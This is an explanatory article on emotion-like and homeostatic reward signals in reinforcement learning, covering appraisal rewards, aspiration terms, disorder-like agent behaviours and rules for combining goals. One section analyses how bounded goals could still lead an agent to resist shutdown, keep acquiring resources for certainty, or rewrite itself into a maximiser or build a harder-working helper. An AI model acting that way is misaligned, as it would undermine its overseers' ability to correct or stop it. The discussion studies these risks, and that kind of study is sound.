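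In *Emergence of emotional appraisal signals in reinforcement learning agents* (2015), Sequeira, Melo and Paiva didn't specify which appraisals the agent should use. They built reward signals with genetic programming, which produces formulas by recombining and mutating the most successful ones. The formulas used quantities that a reinforcement learner already tracks, such as visit counts and value estimates. They then looked for a small set of evolved signals that worked across tasks, and found that these also helped in environments other than those they evolved in.

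*Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) lists advantage, novelty and predictability among the evolved signals, and matches them with the psychological appraisals of valence, novelty and coping potential. Advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than the state's average. It is a plausible stand-in for valence because it is positive when an action is better than expected.

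The resemblance between the evolved formulas and emotional appraisals has some significance because nobody designed the search to find it. But it is less surprising given the inputs, since a formula evolved from visit counts will often measure novelty, and one evolved from value estimates will often measure whether something is good or bad. People also matched the formulas to appraisals after the search had finished, using a list broad enough to fit many formulas. The experiment best supports a modest convergence, in which the signals that help a limited learner overlap with the questions that appraisal theorists think people ask about events.

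### A reward for never being satisfied

People get used to good things, and they compare what they have with what they might have had. Rachit Dubey, Tom Griffiths and Peter Dayan asked in *The pursuit of happiness* (2022) why anyone would build a learner that way. They gave simulated agents a reward with three parts:

subjective reward = w₁r + w₂(r − expected r) + w₃(r − aspiration)

Dubey and colleagues gave agents a subjective reward with three parts. The first is the task reward. The second depends on the agent's expectations and fades as a reward becomes familiar, an effect called habituation. The third compares each reward with a standard the agent aspires to. The agents were judged by how much task reward they collected. Agents with the extra terms learned faster and outperformed ordinary agents in a wide range of environments, but they were also less happy, in the sense that their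 subjective reward was lower. Most of the improvement came from the comparison, and adding expectations helped further when rewards were rare or the environment changed.

A mail-sorting robot that thinks only one step ahead illustrates the mechanism. It can drop letters in any of ten trays, and its estimate for each tray starts at 0. The first tray it tries brings a reward of 2, and another would bring 3. With the task reward alone, the first tray soon looks better than the rest, so the robot stays with it and finds the better tray only by a random choice. Suppose instead that the robot has an aspiration of 4 and its subjective reward is the task reward minus that aspiration. The first tray now yields 2 − 4 = −2, which is worse than the 0 it expects from the others. It tries them all and settles on the tray worth 3. This is a better choice than it made with the task reward alone, but each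 letter it puts there brings a subjective reward of −1.

With ten thousand nearly identical trays, the same robot would spend most of its time sampling them. Dubey and colleagues found that such agents do perform badly when they have too many similar options. Comparison is also harmful if the aspiration keeps rising. The robot judged the trays it hasn't tried recently against a lower standard, so it overestimates them and keeps switching.

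In the boxes experiment, a slightly negative reward for hunger had the same effect as a fixed aspiration. An engineer can get much of the benefit without invoking dissatisfaction by setting the critic's initial estimates high. The effect of high initial estimates fades, however, while an aspiration that adjusts to the agent's rewards keeps it exploring when the environment changes. A fixed aspiration only subtracts a constant from every reward, so it has no lasting effect on the prediction error. Whether the agent is unhappy therefore depends on whether happiness is taken to be the reward or the prediction error.

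### A driver's pulse

In *Visceral Machines* (2019), Daniel McDuff and Ashish Kapoor based part of an agent's reward on the human body's response to stress. When a person is startled or under stress, blood vessels in the fingers narrow and each heartbeat moves less blood through them. McDuff and Kapoor measured this in four people driving a simulated car, and trained a neural network to predict the strength of the pulse from the view of the road. A driving agent then learned from the task reward combined with the network's prediction, so it got less reward in scenes that would make a human driver tense.

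Agents trained on the task reward combined with a network's predictions of a driver's pulse learned faster and collided less often than agents trained on the task reward alone. Crashes are rare and provide little information about the seconds before them, but a driver's pulse changes as the car approaches a wall. The network can therefore give the agent many small penalties before a crash. The task reward is still necessary because a car rewarded only for keeping its passengers calm would earn the most by staying parked.

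Of the rewards in this section, this one can most reasonably be called emotional, because it comes from measured human reactions. It still functions as a learned estimate of danger. It was also learned from only four drivers, and an agent trained with it would inherit their errors in judging danger. People can be calm during a real hazard, such as a slowly worsening skid, and tense when there is no danger.

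### Turning one setting too far

Thirst penalties help only within a narrow range. In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2027) deliberately explored what happens outside such a range, using 1,375 training runs in small grid worlds. The agent computes six appraisals at every step, including coping potential, which is the share of known hazards outside its view. In each experiment, Prasad changed one setting by increasing amounts and recorded a behaviour chosen in advance.

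| Label | What changes | What Prasad measured | Unchanged agent | Four rising doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Penalty for hazards in view | Choice of the risky, more valuable goal | 0.73 | 0.43, 0.20, 0.10, 0.00 |
| Mania | Penalty for hazards out of view | Death rate | 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.26, 0.70 |
| Compulsive checking | Bonus for returning to a checkpoint | Checking rate | 0.00 | 0.00, 0.16, 0.26, 0.29 |
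| Depression | Cost for each move forward | Share of moves forward | 0.81 | 0.73, 0.71, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Impulsivity | Lower discount factor | Choice of the nearer reward | 0.46 | 0.61, 0.56, 1.00, 0.94 |
| Addiction | Repeatable bonus on one tile | Time on that tile | 0.00 | 0.02, 0.00, 0.50, 0.76 |
| Post-traumatic stress | Shock on the short route | Distance from the shock | 2.20 | 2.99, 3.22, 3.88, 5.76 |

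Several of these behaviours hardly change as the signal gets stronger, then change abruptly. On one lava grid, raising the mania penalty from 0.03 to 0.1 increased the death rate from 0 to 88 per cent. On another grid, the same penalty caused no deaths at any strength. The smallest penalty for moving, 0.01 per step, left agents on one lava grid almost as active as before but made agents on another stop moving. A signal tested in one environment could therefore produce very different behaviour in another.

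The checking bonus shows how hard it can be to design a reward that has the intended effect. Prasad first tried to increase checking by penalising uncertainty, but the agents became more decisive and checked less. A fixed bonus for each visit to the checkpoint had no effect below a threshold, and above it the agents did nothing but check. Checking increased gradually only when the bonus halved with each further visit.

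Simple arithmetic explains some of the thresholds. In the impulsivity test, a reward of 0.5 lay about three steps away and a reward of 1 about nine steps away. These are worth the same when the discount factor γ is about 0.89, since γ⁶ is then 0.5. The agents switched to the nearer reward when Prasad lowered γ from 0.9 to 0.8. The addiction result has a similar explanation. With the usual γ of 0.99, a bonus that the agent can collect on every step is worth up to 100 times its size, so even a tiny one can outweigh a goal that is rewarded only once.

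Agents in the mania setting may die because the penalty favours ending the episode early, rather than because they seek out threats, as Prasad suggests. The penalty applies on nearly every step when no hazard is near, so it acts much like a negative constant. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and lies ten steps away, with lava three steps away. At a penalty of 0.3 per step, reaching the goal totals −2 and walking into the lava totals −0.9, so the lava is the better choice. At 0.1 per step, the totals are 0 and −0.3, and the goal is better. However, this explanation doesn't easily account for why the deaths stopped when Prasad combined the mania setting with a lower discount factor, since ending the episode early would still have spared the agent some penalties.

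The anxiety result is more solid. In that test, agents chose between a valuable goal behind a corridor lined with lava and an equally distant goal that was safe to reach but worth 15 per cent as much. When Prasad kept the strongest penalty but scrambled its timing, so that it no longer coincided with hazards in view, the agents largely stopped avoiding the risky goal. This shows that they were responding to the penalty's link to hazards and not just to its size. The evidence for an effect from the weakest penalty is less convincing. Agents with that penalty chose the risky goal 43 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 18 points, compared with 53 per cent for agents with appraisals but no penalty.

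Prasad then removed the penalties from the worst-affected agents and continued their training. Mania, checking and addiction vanished, but anxiety and post-traumatic avoidance mostly persisted. Agents chose the feared route 20 per cent of the time, plus or minus 39 points, which is the result you would get if one run in five recovered completely. An agent that never takes the feared route can't learn that it has become harmless. Adding a reward for reaching that route also failed, because no agent went there to collect it. Penalising the safe route and slowly withdrawing the penalty worked. After that, the anxious agents took the risky route 93 per cent of the time, more often than agents that had never been anxious.

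These are similarities in behaviour, as Prasad acknowledges, and nobody has checked them against patient data. The lasting avoidance is the most important finding for designers, because a badly chosen fear setting can make an agent keep avoiding things even after the setting is changed.

### What the emotion label adds

Hilpert and colleagues write that emotion models based on reinforcement learning have improved learning efficiency. Individual experiments support this, but nearly all of them used grids simple enough for a person to solve at a glance, and many compared a tuned reward with an untuned one. A generic intrinsic reward can also make agents perform worse. In Prasad's comparisons, agents with a standard curiosity bonus entered the lava while exploring and reached the goal in 6 per cent of episodes on one grid and none on another, while agents with only the task reward reached it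 every time.

According to Hilpert and colleagues' summary of a 2026 taxonomy by Matthew Barthet and colleagues, affect can enter reinforcement learning by shaping the reward, by driving the policy, or as part of the agent's description of its state. Nearly all the experiments above test the first use, so there is little evidence on the other two. Prasad's controls test the third, because some agents' critics received the six appraisals with no change to the reward, and others received random numbers instead. On three of the four main grids, plain agents already succeeded every time, so the appraisals could not raise the success rate. On the fourth, agents succeeded 30 per cent of the time with no appraisals, 30 per cent with random numbers and 10 per cent with the real appraisals.

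The names can also be misleading. Prasad's "novelty" measures how far the agent's action probabilities are from uniform. For an agent with three actions, it is 0 when all are equally likely and about 0.66 when one has a probability of 98 per cent. It is therefore highest when the agent strongly favours one action, which is more typical of a familiar corridor than a new one, and it rises together with the appraisal called "certainty". The anxiety penalty has a better name, but its formula is just a weight times the share of hazards in view, and the agent would learn the same thing if the penalty were called something else.

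In the first survey of the field, published in 2018, Moerland and colleagues treat appraisal as the emotional counterpart of intrinsic motivation, and bodily needs as the counterpart of extrinsic motivation. They take the distinction between the two kinds of reward from Singh and colleagues, who came to doubt that it is sharp. In Singh and colleagues' view, a reward for play and a reward for food differ only in how directly they lead to fitness. An appraisal-based reward would then be judged like any other, by whether agents trained on it do better on the measure the designer cares about.

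Psychology can still help designers decide what to try. Adjusting the weights of four appraisals is a much smaller search than testing 54,000 reward functions, and Prasad based the remedy for the anxious agents on exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear without retreating to safety. The emotional label matters more directly when the aim is to behave like a person. *Play with Emotion* (2022) rewards agents in a racing game for matching human players' patterns of emotion as well as their driving, and a signal unrelated to human emotion would not serve that aim. Such work is still new. In *Affectively Framework* (2024), Barthet, Gallotta and colleagues wrote that no reinforcement learning framework yet included models of human affect in its observations or rewards, and set out to provide one.

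## How can several emotion-like signals be combined into one choice?

The delivery robot may have one signal for charge, another for lateness and a third for people nearby, but it can take only one action at a time. When the signals favour different actions, its choice depends on the rule that combines them. The simplest rule is to add them, though addition can't produce every choice a designer might want. Sequeira, Melo and Paiva's agents added four appraisals to the task reward, using weights that a search had found for each environment.

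### Adding the signals up

A weighted sum multiplies each signal by a preference weight and adds the results:

score(a) = w₁x₁(a) + w₂x₂(a) + …

Here x₁(a) is the first signal's rating of action a, and w₁ is how much that signal counts. The robot takes the action with the highest score.

The ratings need a common scale. Suppose a shortcut through a crowded lobby saves 60 seconds but raises the probability of a collision by 0.29. If the robot weights the two numbers equally, it scores the shortcut at 60 minus 0.29 and takes it. If its designers had measured time in hours, the score would be 0.017 minus 0.29, and the robot would go round. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses the term "commensurating function" for a rule that puts several objectives on one scale, and notes that most AI alignment techniques need one because they optimise a single objective.

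A signal with an unusually large range will outweigh the others. If fear can reach 1,000 and nothing else exceeds 10, fear determines almost every choice that involves it. The designers could rescale every signal to run from 0 to 1, but then a real emergency can't count for more than 1, and three minor conveniences at 0.4 each would add up to more.

When signals are combined as a weighted sum, some balanced options can't be chosen whatever the weights. For example, suppose two signals rate three options at (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If the first signal has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the options score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the weights is always at least a half, so one of the extreme options always scores at least 5 and beats the balanced one. If the balanced option were rated (6, 6), it would score highest for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. A higher level that learns to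 change the weights over time could alternate between the extremes, but it could not choose (4, 4) either.

This is a fault only if the robot can't make up a shortfall later. If the signals stand for parcels and charge, alternating between the extremes gives an average of (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both signals. But if one signal stands for the safety of people in the corridor, a zero one day may mean a broken leg, which extra care the next day can't undo.

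In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) point out that plain addition is adequate only for what economists call perfect substitutes, where more of one good fully makes up for less of another. They recommend concave functions, which count each further unit for less than the one before. With square roots, the extreme options score √10 + √0, or about 3.2, and the balanced option scores √4 + √4 = 4.

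### Looking only at the worst-off signal

A stricter rule scores each option by its lowest rating:

score(a) = the smallest of x₁(a), x₂(a), …

The balanced option now scores 4 and the extremes score 0. Juechems and Summerfield's *Where does value come from?* describes an experiment that paid people by this rule. Participants stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money according to the smaller count, so 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. On each trial they chose between offers of different numbers of animals. Their choices depended about equally on which offer was larger and on which animal they had fewer of.

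Someone short of lions who looked only at the next payment would have ignored the size of the elephant offer. But a large batch of elephants can still be worth taking if plenty of trials remain to find lions, and a countdown showed participants how many were left. The experiment shows that people can manage a worst-off rule sensibly when their pay depends on it, but not that they use one unprompted.

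The rule ignores every rating except the lowest, so it prefers an action rated (4, 4) to one rated (3.9, 100). It also fails if a broken sensor reports a temperature rating of 0 whatever the robot does. Every action then scores 0, and the robot has no reason to deliver parcels or avoid walls. Breaking ties by the second-lowest rating would solve the sensor problem, but the rule would still prefer (4, 4) to (3.9, 100). The ratings also need a common scale, because otherwise the rule can't meaningfully identify the lowest one.

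### Strict priority and thresholds

Strict priority doesn't require a common scale. The designers rank the needs, and the robot compares its options on the top need alone. It considers the second need only if options tie on the first, and so on.

Continuous quantities almost never tie, however, so lower-ranked signals almost never affect the choice. If charge comes first, the robot prefers ending the day with 80.1 per cent charge and no deliveries to ending it with 80.0 per cent and every parcel delivered. If safety comes first and leaving the dock raises the probability of a collision by one in a million, the robot never leaves.

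The usual remedy is a threshold. The robot counts charge only up to, say, 30 per cent, so it treats all plans that keep it above that level as equal on charge and chooses between them by deliveries. It also treats any collision risk below an agreed level as equally acceptable. Small birds seem to do something similar. According to Juechems and Summerfield, they make riskier foraging choices at dusk, when they need to reach the energy level required to survive a cold night.

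With a single threshold, a tiny change in battery level can change what the robot does. If the threshold is 30 per cent, the robot abandons an urgent parcel at 29.9 per cent to gain a tenth of a per cent. It may then charge to 30, leave, drop to 29.9 within a few metres and turn back. Engineers avoid these repeated trips by using two thresholds, as in a thermostat, so that the robot starts charging at 20 per cent and doesn't stop until 80. They call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis.

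### Drives and set points

Another way to soften the edge is to let a need become gradually more pressing the further the robot is from where it should be. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked this out for animals, reviving a theory of motivation that the psychologist Clark Hull proposed in the 1940s. Each bodily quantity, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a set point. Drive measures how far the body is from its set points, and reward is the fall in drive. In the simplest version, for one quantity h with set point h*,

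D(h) = (h* − h)²

reward = D(h before) − D(h after)

Suppose the robot's charge runs from 0 to 10, with a set point of 8 because batteries wear faster when full. If the charge is 2, adding three units raises it to 5, drive falls from 36 to 9, and the reward is 27. If the charge is already 7, the same three units raise it to 10, drive rises from 1 to 4, and the reward is −3. No fixed reward for charging could reflect that the same action is good at one charge level and bad at another.

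The squares also make the robot cautious. At a charge of 2, a guaranteed gain of three units is worth 27. An even chance of gaining six units or nothing is worth either 36 or 0, an average of 18, although the expected gain in charge is also three units.

With several needs, the designer could add up the squares, but each need would then count the same however urgent the others were. Keramati and Gutkin use a more general formula:

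D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The squared distance is the case n = 2, m = 1. They show that when n is greater than m and m is greater than 1, the formula reproduces four effects seen in experiments on deprived animals: larger portions are more rewarding, each extra bit adds less reward, the same portion is worth more to a hungrier animal, and a strong unrelated need makes a portion worth less. For instance, calcium deprivation reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus, and hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

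The last effect is a mild form of priority. Suppose n = 4 and m = 2, which for a single need gives the squared distance again. If the robot's charge is two units below its set point and everything else is fine, gaining one unit is worth 4 − 1 = 3. If its motor temperature is also three units off, the same unit of charge is worth √97 − √82, or about 0.8. The robot will usually cool its motor first, though it could still choose a large enough gain in charge. The distances still need comparable units, so replacing fixed rewards with set points does not remove the problem of scale.

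### Why the route to the set point matters

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent which maximises this reward also keeps itself as close as possible to its set points over time, provided it discounts the future. In discrete steps, with D₀ as the present drive, the proof takes one line:

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so it can raise the total only by lowering the later drives. If γ is 1, every drive between the first and last cancels out. A robot could then spend all day with its battery almost empty without reducing its total, as long as it recharged by the evening.

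Keramati and Gutkin take this to explain why animals discount at all, but the explanation depends on their definition of reward. An agent that received −D at every step would have good reason to stay near its set point even without discounting.

The formula also closely resembles the shaping rewards that Andrew Ng and colleagues showed to leave an agent's goal unchanged. If Φ is the negative of drive, the shaping reward is D(s) − γD(s′), whereas the homeostatic reward is D(s) − D(s′). The homeostatic reward therefore equals the shaping reward minus (1 − γ)D(s′), a small penalty on every step for being away from the set point. This penalty gives the agent its goal, and the shaping reward only helps it learn.

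### What the model explains in animals

Alcohol lowers body temperature. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, animals received a daily alcohol injection, always after the same distinctive cue. Their temperature fell sharply on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

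The simulated agents learned to warm up early when they saw the cue, because they counted all the changes in drive over the following 24 hours, which made early warming worthwhile. An ordinary thermostat can't do this, because it acts only once the temperature is wrong. The behavior was also hard to explain with Hull's theory, since an animal that warms itself at a normal temperature increases its drive.

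A second experiment separates learning from satisfaction. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water instead. One group received the water in the mouth and the other directly into the stomach. The first group soon switched to the yellow key, pecked faster and faster, and slowed down once they had drunk enough. The second group never switched to it, although it supplied the same amount of water.

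If reward were the actual fall in thirst, both groups should have learned. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that the brain estimates the coming fall from taste and other sensations in the mouth. This also explains why animals work for saccharin, a sweetener with no calories. With this assumption, their simulation matches both groups. Experimenters also found that animals that get part of their water by mouth and part by tube stop drinking after the same total amount. The model reproduces this because water changes the body's state whether or not the animal tastes it.

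To explain overeating, they add a bonus T for very tasty food, regardless of the animal's need. Suppose the bonus is 4 per unit and the animal is at its set point. The first extra unit raises drive by 1, the second by 3 and the third by 5, so an animal that looks one step ahead eats two units too many and stops. A robot with a set point for charge and a separate bonus for docking would overcharge in the same way.

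The theory accounts for many findings with a few assumptions, but most of the evidence in the 2014 paper comes from simulating known results, and the bonus for tasty food was added to produce overeating. The theory's predictions are a better test. For example, if each lever press suddenly brings an eighth as much food, an animal should press in a short burst before settling at its new rate, whereas older homeostatic models predict no burst. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* has since applied the theory to the appetite for salt.

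### Who supplies the reward?

Juechems and Summerfield use set points to explain where an animal's rewards come from. The delivery robot gets its rewards from its designers, but an animal's environment doesn't supply a reward signal. The taste of an apple reaches the brain as sensory input, just as its colour does, and the animal has to work out for itself whether the taste is good. Juechems and Summerfield call this problem the reward paradox.

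They propose that animals track where they are and where they want to be on many dimensions at once, and that reward is progress toward where they want to be. For people, the dimensions include financial stability, moral worth and professional status as well as hunger and thirst. A student who decides to become a lawyer picks a desired state without comparing every possible future, and studying for her exams is rewarding because it brings her closer to that state.

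To combine the dimensions, they use a distance with an adjustable exponent k:

distance = (gap₁ᵏ + gap₂ᵏ + …)^(1/k)

This puts addition and the worst-off rule on a single scale. Give both signals in the earlier example a set point of 10, and the options leave these distances:

| Option | Gaps | k = 1 | k = 2 | Very large k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) or (0, 10) | 0 and 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| (4, 4) | 6 and 6 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 |

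At k = 1 the gaps add up, and an extreme option is closest. The balanced option becomes the closest at a k of about 1.4. As k grows, the distance depends increasingly on the largest gap, so the method approaches the worst-off rule. A designer can therefore use k to set how much imbalance to tolerate instead of choosing between the two rules.

Some of the evidence for this account is fairly weak. Juechems and Summerfield cite a 1997 study in which New York taxi drivers seemed to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on busy days when another hour would have paid well. The economist Henry Farber later examined a much larger set of taxi records and found little sign of such targets. Some single brain cells respond to the value of a drink whatever its flavour, which suggests that the brain values at least some rewards on a common scale. This fits a weighted sum at least as well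 as it fits a map of separate needs.

They also accept that people do some things just because they like them, such as eating dessert when full. The bigger gap is that they don't fully explain where set points come from. The one for thirst is presumably innate, but nobody is born with a set point for being a lawyer. Juechems and Summerfield mention social influence and reasoning from simpler needs, but admit that they don't know how people's goals arise. The paradox is now about the origin of goals, because an animal that can compute its own reward from a goal still needs the goal. The delivery robot avoids this problem because its designers chose its set point of 8.

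### Do set points restrain an agent?

A set point of 8 gives a robot a reason to stop charging, which it would lack if every unit of charge earned a reward. Some researchers therefore see homeostatic goals as a safety measure against agents that pursue one thing without limit. Pihlakas and Kuriakose stress that too much of a homeostatic quantity harms the goal it serves, as well as wasting resources that other goals could use.

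They tested whether language models respect such limits. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each played four simple text games, with ten runs of 100 steps per game. In one, the model had to keep a bodily level near a target while random events pushed the level up and down. At each step, the model saw the full history of its actions and rewards and chose how much to consume. It earned one point for each unit consumed, but whenever the level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost ten points for every unit of that distance. Both models mostly did well.

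When the models had to manage two independent levels, both sometimes pushed one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept the first level within about 10 units of its target but raised the second faster and faster, until it was 10,984 units too high. On that step, the model consumed 325 units, which earned 325 points but incurred a penalty of about 110,000. In another run, it behaved sensibly for 41 steps before it began to overshoot.

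In the fourth game, the model divided up to ten units per step between two stocks. Neither stock had an upper target, but each extra unit in a stock was worth less than the last. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with fairly even splits, then put all ten units into the first stock from step 11 onwards. It ended with 1,076 units in one stock and 154 in the other. An even division would have earned about a third more from harvesting and avoided large penalties for imbalance. A hint that balance was beneficial improved the results, but failures still occurred.

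Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe these models as resembling runaway optimisers. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the models copied their own recent behaviour, and the runs they print fit it well. In the worst run, the amounts for the second level rose from 15 to 325 in steps of five, with a few interruptions, which looks like continuing a number sequence. In a potato-harvesting game, GPT-4o mini fell into repeating 2, 3, 4, which is also a pattern but doesn't look greedy.

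Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose not to report overall scores, so it is hard to tell how common the failures were. Both models were small and date from 2024. More importantly, they had only read about a homeostatic reward in a prompt and had not been trained on one. The simulated animals of Keramati and Gutkin, which did learn from such a reward, stayed near their set points. One began 30 units away without knowing which direction was better, and never went beyond 40 in a million steps. The language-model results are a reason not to rely on describing a limit to a model. They are weak evidence about agents that learn from one, although Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that training on weighted sums of rewards may itself teach models to neglect all but one objective.

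### Wanting to be certain

Even an agent that fully accepts its target may not stop after reaching it. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made ten, it can always do slightly better by checking the count. A passage quoted in *A Little Puzzle about Termination* adds that the agent may keep acquiring resources to run more tests.

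The squared distance has this property too. If the robot isn't sure of its charge, its expected drive is

expected drive = (set point − best estimate)² + variance of the estimate

If the gauge has a typical error of 1 unit, the expected drive is 1 even when the best estimate is exactly 8. A gauge ten times as accurate would let the robot correct its charge more precisely and cut the expected drive to 0.01, a gain of 0.99. The next tenfold improvement would gain 0.0099, and the one after that 0.000099. The gains never reach zero, so a robot with nothing else to do would keep improving its gauge forever.

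But these gains shrink quickly. If the energy or time used for each improvement subtracts 0.001 from its value, the robot stops after two. An agent built to maximize paperclips has no such stopping point, because its ten-billionth paperclip adds as much value as its first. Bounded goals therefore reduce the incentive for extreme measures, but the agent will stop only if effort carries a penalty or other needs require its time.

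A set point that the agent must hold indefinitely can also give it a reason to stay switched on. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that almost any goal that extends into the future makes survival useful. Whether this applies to the robot depends on how its designers count rewards after shutdown. If rewards end at shutdown, a robot already at its set point loses no reward by being switched off, since its drive can only rise from there. If the designers also count the battery running down to 0 afterwards, shutdown lowers the robot's total reward by 64, which gives it a reason to resist.

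A penalty on effort also has a loophole. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that an agent content with any plan whose expected result reaches a threshold will often find it easy to get there by rewriting itself as a maximiser. A reader's comment gives an example. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips. She will get 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she can take 9, or refuse and receive 10. She knows that she would accept the 9, so her expected total is 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she turns herself into a maximiser before the toss, she will refuse the 9 and receive 10 if she wins, which raises her expected total to 9.

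Other readers objected that this agent has no penalty for excess. An agent that counts 11 paperclips as a failure would have no use for a helper that makes as many as it can. This objection resolves the problem of quantity, and it favours set points over thresholds. It doesn't resolve the problem of certainty, because a tireless helper with the right target would still check and guard the ten paperclips endlessly. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an easily satisfied AI might find building a harder-working one about as easy as doing the job itself. If the delivery robot's effort penalty covers only its own motors and processor, handing the gauge to another machine that works on it all night would add almost nothing to that penalty.

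## Can a higher-level goal learn to set the priorities of lower ones?

With fixed weights and set points, the designers decide in advance how much each signal counts, but the right weights depend on the situation. When the delivery robot's battery is at 15 per cent, charging is urgent if there is a free charger down the corridor, but if every charger in the building is broken, the robot may as well deliver one more parcel. The designers could write a rule for each such case, but only if they anticipated it.

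In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Shiqi Liu and colleagues had an agent learn its preference weights. An outer network set the weights, an inner controller acted on them, and training rewarded the outer network only for keeping the agent alive. In two small grid worlds, this worked a little better than rules written by hand and a little worse than training an agent directly on survival.

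### Emotion as competition between goals

Liu and colleagues call the learned weights "emotional preferences", drawing on the psychologist Agnes Moors's goal-directed theory. In this theory, a person who notices a discrepancy between her situation and one of her goals gains a further goal of reducing it. Many other theories, which Moors calls stimulus-driven, tie an emotional reaction to the kind of event that provokes it, so that people fight threats they can control and flee from those they can't.

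In *The Integrated Theory of Emotional Behavior Follows a Radically Goal-directed Approach*, Moors gives the example of a person insulted by a colleague. She can shout, joke or walk away. She can also give up the goal of being respected at work, or reinterpret the insult as a desperate cry for attention. She picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value of its outcome multiplied by how likely she thinks that outcome is. The result starts another cycle.

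Several of these cycles can run at once and compete for control of behaviour. The cycles people call emotional tend to have a highly valued goal at stake, but they use the same mechanisms as any other decision. Stussi, Gaudré and Sander apply the theory to doomscrolling, the compulsive reading of bad news, in *Demystifying the Role of Goal-Related Processes in Explaining the Effects of Emotion*. People who care more about reducing uncertainty than about hearing good news are more prone to it, so the problem may lie in how they rank their goals.

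*The role of stimulus-driven versus goal-directed processes in fight and flight tendencies* (Moors, Fini and colleagues, 2019) tested Moors's theory on 30 students, who played a street artist defending a hat full of money from three thieves. Only fighting worked against one thief, only fleeing worked against another, and nothing worked against the third. A stimulus-driven account predicts an urge to fight the two beatable thieves and flee from the unbeatable one. Moors's theory predicts an urge to do whatever works, and passivity when nothing does.

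The students' choices fitted her theory, but the students had already practised the correct responses. To detect earlier impulses, Moors and colleagues stimulated the motor cortex with a magnetic pulse 450 milliseconds after a thief appeared, and measured the response in the muscles of each hand. The right hand responded more when fighting was best, and the left hand when fleeing was best. But the students had learned to fight with one hand and flee with the other. The team acknowledges that the result supports the theory only if this training did not override a natural link between the right hand and fighting.

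In *Some Reflections on the Goal-Directed Theory of Emotion*, David Pineda-Oliva accepts that emotions involve decisions but argues that the goal-directed theory has trouble explaining some positive and some extreme emotions. He also thinks it needs a second mechanism to explain emotions that persist against a person's own judgement, such as fear of flying in someone who believes flying is safe.

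### One network sets the weights, another acts

The inner controller has a critic that estimates a separate value for each objective. If the robot's objectives are parcels and charge, Q₁(s, a, w) is the future parcel reward it can expect after taking action a in state s, and Q₂(s, a, w) is the future charge reward. Both depend on the weights w, because the weights affect what the robot will do later. It then takes

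the action a that maximises w₁Q₁(s, a, w) + w₂Q₂(s, a, w) + …

The outer network takes in the current state and outputs w, which has one nonnegative weight per objective, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose that delivering has values of 8 for parcels and 1 for charge, and docking has values of 3 for parcels and 6 for charge. (To keep the arithmetic short, these invented values stay the same whatever the weights.) With weights of 0.8 on parcels and 0.2 on charge, delivering scores 6.6 and docking 3.6, so the robot delivers. With the weights reversed, delivering scores 2.4 and docking 5.4, so it docks.

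Liu and colleagues train the system in two stages. They first train the inner controller under many different weights until it can act on any of them, and then freeze it. Next, they train the outer network, which receives a reward of 1 for every step the agent survives and 0 when the game ends. A second critic estimates how long the agent will survive, with later steps discounted, if the outer network chooses weights w in state s. The outer network then adjusts its output towards weights with higher estimates. It gets no reward for collecting energy, so it has to learn from the survival reward whether low energy should lead to a higher weight on energy.

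The inner controller's estimates assume that the weights will stay the same for the rest of the game, but the outer network can change them on the next step. The outer critic can partly make up for this because it learns from how long the agent actually survives.

The design fits Moors's theory less well than its name suggests. Once trained, the outer network goes straight from a state to a set of weights without comparing outcomes, which is closer to what she calls stimulus-driven. Moors notes that such links don't adjust when outcomes change, so someone may flee from a venomous snake even when it is behind glass in a zoo. Similarly, if none of the batteries worked, the outer network would keep giving them priority until it was retrained. Liu and colleagues also match their design to evolutionary, network and appraisal theories of emotion. A design that fits four rival theories is poor evidence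 for any of them, though this doesn't affect whether it works.

### Fruit, batteries and danger

The simpler of the two worlds is a 3 by 3 grid containing a tree with one to four fruits and a box with one to three batteries. The agent starts with 6 units of energy, and every action uses one. A fruit gives 5 points of achievement. A battery refills the agent's energy and gives an energy reward of twice the increase. Each action also takes a point off the energy reward. The game ends when the agent asks for help or when it runs out of energy, and running out carries a penalty of 10 achievement points.

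Liu and colleagues compared ways of setting the weights over 200,000 games:

| How the weights are set | Steps survived | Fruits collected | Games in which the agent asks for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by the outer network | 14.97 | 1.37 | 64% |
| By hand: all on energy while batteries remain, then all on achievement | 14.53 | 1.24 | 100% |
| By hand: 0.9 on energy at 3 units or less, otherwise 0.1 | 11.81 | 1.47 | 90% |
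| Fixed: half on each (the best fixed weights) | 12.88 | 1.75 | 100% |
| Fixed: all on energy | 11.98 | 0.43 | 100% |
| Fixed: all on achievement | 10.97 | 1.99 | 100% |
| No weights: agent trained directly on survival | 16.00 | 0.09 | 3% |

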